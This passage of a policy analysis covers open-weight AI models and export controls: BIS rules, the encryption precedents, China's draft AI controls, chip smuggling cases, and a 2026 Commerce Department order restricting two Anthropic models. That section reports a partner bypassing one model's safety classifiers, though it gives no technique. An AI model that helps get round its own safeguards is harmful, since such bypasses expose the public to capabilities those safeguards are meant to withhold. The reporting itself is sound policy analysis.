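The economic case for open weights is strong. Any host can offer a published model, so hosts compete and prices fall towards the cost of computing. According to the congressional report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. Companies can also adapt open models more freely. For example, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models also make it harder for governments to control access to information.

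Open weights also help researchers and, as Hugging Face found after the July break-in, defenders. Researchers could test the weight fingerprints described above only because developers had published the models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which keeps Claude's weights closed, and Nvidia, which publishes some of its models, opposed blanket bans on open-weight models in July.

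The opposing argument is that a company can't answer for a product if it can't identify the users, fix the product or take it back. If an anonymous person strips the safeguards from a published model and uses it in an attack, investigators may identify the model but not the attacker. The victims had no say in the developer's choice to release the model in a form that made this possible.

This argument goes too far if it applies to every open model. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can keep complete logs and answer for how it uses the model, perhaps better than if it depended on a supplier's records. Society also accepts many products that their makers can't trace, such as kitchen knives, and relies on the police to find people who misuse them. And a developer can answer for its decision to publish without knowing every user. Officials can examine which tests it ran, what the results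 were and whether it ignored a warning.

The comparison with knives fails when one user could cause a catastrophe, because punishing the attacker or making the developer pay would not undo mass deaths. The best reason for limiting the publication of weights is therefore that the harm would be irreversible, even if every copy could be traced. For less dangerous models, incomplete tracing is a drawback, but a government would have to weigh it against the cheaper services, independent research and defensive uses that a ban would prevent.

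## Export control: licences, end users and records

A company that ships a server abroad loses track of it, much as a developer does with published weights. Export control still makes the seller responsible for where the server goes and who uses it. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which are civilian products with military uses. The United States and China are now extending them to AI.

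The main US export control rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

### How a seller answers for its buyer

Suppose a dealer in Texas wants to sell 95 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, to a cloud company in Malaysia. The dealer looks up the servers on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items by technical features and gives each class a code. The code and the destination usually determine whether the dealer needs an export licence.

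A licence can come with conditions. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has considered some sales of advanced chips to China case by case since January 2026, but only if the exporter meets certain requirements. These include third-party testing in the United States, customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the buyer and the purpose as well as the country. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence for items others can buy without one. For advanced chips, guidance from BIS (2026) confirms that a sale also needs a licence if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, wherever the customer itself is.

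Many end-use rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, but the EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the rules by not asking questions. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", such as a customer who won't say what a product is for, or a delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder. The seller must resolve any red flag before shipping. BIS added more red flags in December 2024 as part of new controls on chipmaking, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

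The duties still apply after the sale. If the Malaysian company resells the servers to a firm in China, the resale is a re-export and needs an American licence, even though neither company is American. The EAR also cover many foreign-made products, including advanced chips that factories in Taiwan make with American technology.

An export can take place inside the United States. If a dealer shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in Texas, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent US residents are exempt. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) reproduces an older version of the rule, under which inspecting equipment or having a conversation could count as an export.

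The dealer has to keep its records for five years after the export or the last re-export it knows of, and show them to BIS on request. BIS can send an officer to visit the buyer before granting a licence, or afterwards to check that the servers are where they should be. A company that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and BIS doesn't have to prove intent. A wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

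These records would show who bought each server and where the dealer sent it, but not what anyone computed on it.

### Published information and the encryption disputes

The US Export Administration Regulations do not cover most published technology and software. Under *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR, as of August 2026), something is published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. This is why American export control places few limits on open-weight models.

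Export controls on encryption software are the closest precedent for controlling software that people want to publish. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed an arms-export licence, and in 1995 he sued.

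President Clinton moved export control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996, but exporters still needed a licence. The exclusion for published software did not apply to encryption software. In 2001, the rules of the Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was then called, let professors teach other controlled subjects in ordinary courses without a licence but still made an exception for encryption software.

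In *Bernstein*, a federal judge held that source code is speech and that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get government permission before speaking). In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and hardly any court supervision. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with a larger group of judges, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules violated the amendment.

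Under the new rules, anyone could publish encryption source code without waiting for approval if they sent the government the web address or a copy. Companies selling encryption products could use a licence exception after a technical review, and had to report some sales regularly. BIS has loosened the system several times since, and a publisher now has to give notice only if the encryption is non-standard.

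Officials learned from the notice what someone had published and where, but not who had downloaded it. A similar rule for open-weight models would not identify downloaders either, but it would be easy to follow and would avoid most of the constitutional problem, because nobody would need permission to publish.

The earlier, stricter controls had worked badly. Printed books were exempt, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code, shipped the books to Europe and scanned thousands of pages back into a computer. American companies also sold foreigners deliberately weak products with 40-bit keys, which allow

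2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion combinations.

US export rules once generally limited companies to selling weak, "export-grade" encryption abroad. In 1995 a French researcher found one of its keys in eight days using borrowed computers. Many websites still accepted this encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit it against ordinary users. A rule that made AI companies sell weaker safeguards abroad could also create weaknesses that last for years.

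The current rules have one other exception to the freedom to publish. Files ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun remain controlled even when they are on the public internet. BIS could try to write a similar exception for model weights, which are also ready to run. The gun rule gives the government a case against the person who posts a file, but by then the file may have been copied abroad. A court could also find that an exception for weights restricts speech.

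### The abandoned control on model weights

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule expanded the controls on chips and created a code, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), its stated goal was to keep advanced models away from malicious actors while giving trustworthy foreign users access.

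The control covered a model's weights but not access to the model as a service, as Mayer Brown notes on Mondaq (2026). A developer would have needed authorisation to copy the weights to a data centre in another country, and BIS would have had a record of where the most capable models were. Published weights were exempt, so a developer could have needed a licence to share its weights with one foreign partner but not to publish them.

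According to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that its officers would not enforce the rule. The idea was therefore never tested. BIS formally removed code 4E091 in November 2026, in the same document that introduced a replacement for the rest of the rule.

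### Renting computing power

The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. It requires a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. Chinese companies already could not buy the most advanced American chips without a licence, but they had been able to rent them in other countries' data centres.

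The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts one H100 at 15,832 units. The Texas dealer's 95 servers therefore come to

95 × 8 × 15,832 = 12,032,320 units,

which is just over the limit if the Malaysian company rents all of them to Chinese customers. Capacity at several data centres counts together if they share resources and work as one. A Chinese developer might rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies and stay below the limit everywhere, although using them to train a single model could itself make the sites "linked".

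To show that it doesn't know of a forbidden use, the dealer must now collect evidence of how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the dealer knew, unless the dealer resolves the doubt before shipping. In the earlier coding example, the cloud host could see the coding company's account but not the company's users. Under the same principle, the host would have to ask how the company checks those users, and the company's failure to answer would count against the host.

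A licence is also required when a permitted customer uses rented chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A US chip dealer may struggle to trace customers this far removed from its own sale.

The duties continue after delivery. Suppose the Malaysian company serves only local hospitals in its first year and then signs a large Chinese client. BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer, and the company needs its own licence for it. The dealer must warn the company of this duty when selling the servers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The duty applies to anyone who holds the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them.

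BIS now also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties, products, quantities and dates.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that suggest items in an online shop. As written, it does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips.

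The legal basis for BIS's interim final rule on remote access is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models raises the same question. BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments contestable. A company that relied on BIS's earlier advice has good reason to object.

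### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. Six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence. The draft was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

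The draft covers models directly, unlike the November rule in the United States. It would require a licence for a large model's core technology, including its weights and source code, if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten on certain measures. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a separate entry for models trained on "important data", a legal category of information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked.

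The compute test matches the abandoned American one, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no released Chinese model estimated to have reached it by 20 October; the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four Chinese models since mid-2024 did exceed two trillion weights. The top-ten test is the vaguest because the draft names no official ranking and the measures include popularity and training efficiency as well as performance.

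A developer's obligations would depend on how it supplies the model. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) compares several routes.

| How the developer supplies a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| App, website or API run from China | Outside the controls |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | An export that needs a licence |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | An export, perhaps with an automatic licence |
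| Lightweight version on a phone or laptop | Outside the controls, but not precisely defined |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| First publication of weights | Unclear; probably an automatic licence after registration |

The uncertainty about first publication matters most for open-weight models. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source projects would get automatic licences, which would let exports proceed once registered. This resembles the American compromise on encryption. The public-domain exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final list takes effect.

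The API exemption is generous to Chinese companies that sell access abroad, and it means the draft would not trace what foreign customers do with a served model. The exemption covers only restricted models. The list of proposed bans includes models that are trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and offered as services.

Since 16 October, exporters of any listed technology have had to register a transaction before going ahead with it, including transfers they had begun but not completed. They must state the recipient, the user and the intended use. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim system and infers that officials want better data before deciding what to license. Lawmakers elsewhere could also require registration before deciding what to license, since a year of registrations would show them how often developers send weights abroad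 and to whom.

### How well end-use tracing works

Export control violations have led to some large penalties. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. In 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million for selling to a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List and had bought under another name. In both cases the seller still existed, had money and had kept records that investigators could examine.

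Penalties reflect only the violations that authorities found. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Export controls had been in place for years, but outsiders still couldn't estimate the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of ten.

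The licensing records are far more exact, but they leave out smugglers, who don't apply for licences. Documents that a congressional committee chair released in November 2026 show that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None of those chips had shipped as of May.

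Smugglers also falsify the records that export controls rely on. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, in which workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they had sent servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia and set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors, which a simple count would not have detected.

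Inspectors are also scarce. BIS makes over a thousand on-site checks a year, but they cover every kind of controlled product worldwide. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

#### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, shows how slow export enforcement can be even when officials have a suspect. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted chips to China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

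BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Other suppliers had no such official warning in the meantime. The listing followed press reports that American intelligence officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for China. The Chinese government calls the allegation groundless.

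*US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. The listing required only a "significant risk" of diversion, so it does not prove that any chips reached China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a robust effort to prevent leaks. Under the red-flag rules, a seller is supposed to answer that question before shipping.

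The scope of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that it lacks a footnote that usually extends a ban to foreign-made products containing American technology. But according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

Tracing appears to have been of some use in this case. Nvidia had sales records when investigators asked for them, and it stopped selling within about a month. But the records did not show where the chips had ended up, and the official decision took much longer than the request for evidence. Nvidia has since announced that some foreign cloud companies will have to verify the location of its chips, which would give investigators more recent evidence than an invoice.

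### What carries over to models

Several parts of export control would suit models that developers serve or share with selected partners. Rules could require a developer to check who owns each business customer, make resellers do the same for their own customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The developer could also tell each recipient which changes of use need new approval. A rule to keep basic custody records for five years would greatly improve on the 30 days for which the coding company in the earlier example kept its logs.

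The main practical obstacle is the number of customers. A chip dealer may have a few dozen large customers and can wait weeks for a licence, while a popular API gains thousands of accounts a day. Full checks would be realistic only for large customers, resellers, and people seeking access to the most dangerous capabilities or a copy of the weights.

Chips are also scarce, because few factories can make the best ones, and someone who diverts 760 of them has 760 fewer to use elsewhere. Copying weights takes nothing from the original holder. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second, sending it takes

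8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours, and the file passes no customs officer. An inspector can visit a warehouse and, if nobody has set out dummies, confirm that all 95 servers are there. No inspection of a partner's computers can prove that nobody has made another copy of the weights.

Export control also concerns foreign destinations and foreign people. Apart from the rule on deemed exports, it has little to do with a customer in Ohio who misuses an American model, or with the neighbour in the gas case. A general duty to trace models would therefore need a legal basis that does not depend on something crossing a border.

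For published weights, chip controls could partly make up for the missing custody records, since heavily retraining a large model takes many chips and chip suppliers know their buyers. Chip controls work much less well for ordinary use. The November rule's limit is 95 servers, but just two of the Texas dealer's servers together have 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to load and run the trillion-weight model.

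## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's served models, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use them. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), no government had previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

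### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

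The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had also approved the release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell an individual company privately that it now needs an export licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

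Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the main passage. Broadly, "foreign person" means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore covered, for example, a lawyer in Toronto, a German student in Ohio and Anthropic's foreign employees.

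Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening and left its other models running.

### Two accounts of the reason

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave no facts to support it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he says Anthropic refused. He saw the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

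Lawrence (2026) reported for Fox Business that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials were separately worried about Mythos 5 because they thought Anthropic had given it to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

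Anthropic replied on the night of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described the flaw as narrow. The company said the bypass had turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said officials had given it only verbal evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

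Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. It reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most advanced result in Amazon's report.

If those tests are right, the flaw gave attackers almost nothing new. But the tests don't fully resolve the officials' concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, and a small gap in them could be an early sign of a larger one. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a bypass that works broadly.

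The dispute about Anthropic's response is harder to judge. Sacks said Anthropic refused a request, but Anthropic mentioned neither a request nor a refusal in its statement. Relations were already bad, because the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, which made it easier to suspect that a grudge was behind it.

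### Approved users and the GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick eased it for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to institutions named in an annex and their foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

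OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, also to a short list of users. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

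OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that US officials would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. About 20 companies got the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI objected to the process becoming "the long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen what could happen to a company the government considered uncooperative.

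Lutnick withdrew the Anthropic order on 30 June.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On sale to the public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Permitted for more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Back for a set of US organisations |

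In return, Anthropic committed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms of these commitments are not public. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

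Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic said the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick restricted the model.

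The government continued to influence access to Mythos 5 after the order ended. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it said it was still coordinating with officials on when other American and foreign partners could get access to the model.

### Why Anthropic could not separate its users

The order took effect immediately, but Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company knew which model each account used, and it had required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses. But its custody record was incomplete, because a list of accounts doesn't show users' nationalities.

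A user's location does not reliably show whether they are a foreign person. The German student in Ohio may have an American bank card and an American network address, while an American working in Paris may have neither. If Anthropic had blocked every connection from abroad, it would still have been serving foreign persons inside the United States, contrary to the order. Business accounts were even harder to screen because each may have thousands of users.

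Even a very good check would have left a large legal risk. Suppose a developer has six million foreign users and a nationality check that stops 99.9% of them:

6,000,000 × 0.001 = 6,000 foreign users still have access.

If each of them counted as one violation, at the usual maximum civil penalty of about $375,000, the total would be

6,000 × $375,000 = $2.25 billion.

The government would probably never seek that much, but it could impose civil penalties without proving intent, so a careful lawyer would have advised a complete shutdown.

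The 2026 order depended on records of customers' nationality, which export officials had never asked cloud companies to collect. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) told a company that a cloud provider is "not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer".

The permission of 26 June avoided the problem by naming institutions instead of sorting people by nationality. Anthropic could check about a hundred customers against a list, and each institution already knew who its employees were. The permission also covered their foreign employees, so nobody had to check anyone's nationality. OpenAI's preview worked similarly, with about 20 companies whose names the government had. This approach suits a model for specialists much better than one with millions of individual users.

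Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. If Anthropic had had records of its users' nationality, it might have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. But developers would have to hold identity information on millions of people. The records would also do little to stop a foreign intelligence service, which can use false papers or fraudulent accounts, as the distillers did.

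Nationality was also a poor measure of the danger officials described. The order would have let any American keep using Fable 5, including a criminal who knew about the bypass.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22 of the export regulations. Section 4817 lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security, including by telling a person that a licence is required. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

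The U.S. Code limits the power to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several agencies identify the technology together, in a process that includes public comment. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter didn't need one. Even if that is true of the letter, it doesn't explain how the government had identified the technology. In 2018 BIS asked for public comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but asking about a broad category is not the same as deciding to control it.

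The Commerce Department could argue that Congress allowed "interim controls" for cases too urgent for public comment. The text only partly supports this, because interim controls also apply to technology that the government has already identified. The secretary must also consider which countries face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology when setting the level of control, but Lutnick's order treated Canada and Russia alike.

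Section 4817 also excludes material that another statute protects from economic sanctions, including "informational materials" such as books and films. Because section 4817 expressly refers to this protection, the protection limits at least one of Lutnick's two grounds, although the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as a feature of sanctions law that the export regulations lack. No court has decided whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

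Section 744.22 covers military intelligence and applies to China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and embargoed states such as Iran. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows the bureau to require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence user.

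The best defence of the order's worldwide scope is that Chinese intelligence officers could avoid using a Chinese account by working through a company in a third country, as the buyers of smuggled chips did. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk some factual basis, but says a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, has no precedent. It is also hard to see how "specific exports" can mean all exports of a product to everyone.

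Applying for a licence would probably not have helped Anthropic. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds apply only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. Exporting a model means sending it abroad or releasing its technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. A Fable 5 user types a request and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code.

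Of the three things Rozenshtein says the government might control, the model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. Among the people covered by the order, only Anthropic's foreign employees could have had access to the weights. The order therefore had its strongest legal basis when applied to these employees, but this may also have done the most harm to safety, because it risked locking out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

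The second possibility is the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build a cyberattack tool might qualify. But most answers don't involve controlled items, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves without identifying any such item.

The third is access to the running model. The Commerce Department could argue that access amounts to releasing the technology because a user can distill the model from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. BIS also explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

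Three earlier advisory opinions point the same way:

- **2009:** Selling computing capacity over the internet is a service outside the export regulations, as long as the provider sends the customer no controlled software or technology.
- **2011:** A cloud provider doesn't need deemed-export licences for the foreign administrators who maintain its systems. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reads the opinion as making the cloud user generally responsible for export compliance.
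- **2014:** A foreign customer who uses software on an American server without downloading it has not received an export of software.

All three opinions were about ordinary cloud services, and each answered one company's question about particular facts. The last, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), also leaves the government some discretion, because it adds that there "may be export of technology in this context" without explaining when. Still, companies had relied on the opinions for years. In May 2026 the bureau still had the cloud opinions on its website, and it had not told the industry of any change in its position.

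In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology, but the bill has not become law. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this authority in June. That is reasonable evidence but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. The November rule on rented chips has a somewhat stronger legal basis because it attaches the licence to hardware that crosses a border, whereas nothing had been shipped in June.

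### The Legion lawsuit

On 23 June, an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government over the order in federal court in Washington. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers, had built its product around Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary order against enforcement in the meantime, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

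Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and interfered with its contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials.

The case would have been difficult even with good arguments about the text. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts decisions under the Act from the ordinary statutory rules on public consultation and judicial review. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside their powers, but courts set a high bar for the second claim.

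No judge ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. The government can therefore make the same legal argument again, and the next company to challenge it will have no ruling to cite.

### Who had to answer to whom

The order met nearly all of the test for a binding duty set out earlier, although a binding duty is not necessarily predictable or fair. It fell short only on evidence, because neither side could readily tell which users were foreign. Anthropic obeyed within hours. The order named the company, the act, the official in charge and the penalties, whereas the White House Accord, signed three months later, states no penalty.

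The Commerce Department held Anthropic to a standard that nobody had published. No rule specified how well a safeguard had to work, or how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Spencer Fane found no criteria for future orders in Lutnick's final letter, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic restored access to its models by negotiating, which is easier for a company valued at over $900 billion than for a start-up.

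On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Keeping the letter secret also made it harder to hold the government to account. The public learned its contents only because reporters obtained it. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. The members asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw, and what would persuade the department to withdraw the order.

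At the July hearing, Kessler said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on "a phone call". He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When a member asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's distribution.

Customers had the least protection. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department had to warn them that they might suddenly lose access to a product they had paid for. Spencer Fane now advises companies to cover that possibility in their contracts by requiring the supplier to report any threatened export order and help the customer move to another model.

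## Product safety law: identification, reporting and recall

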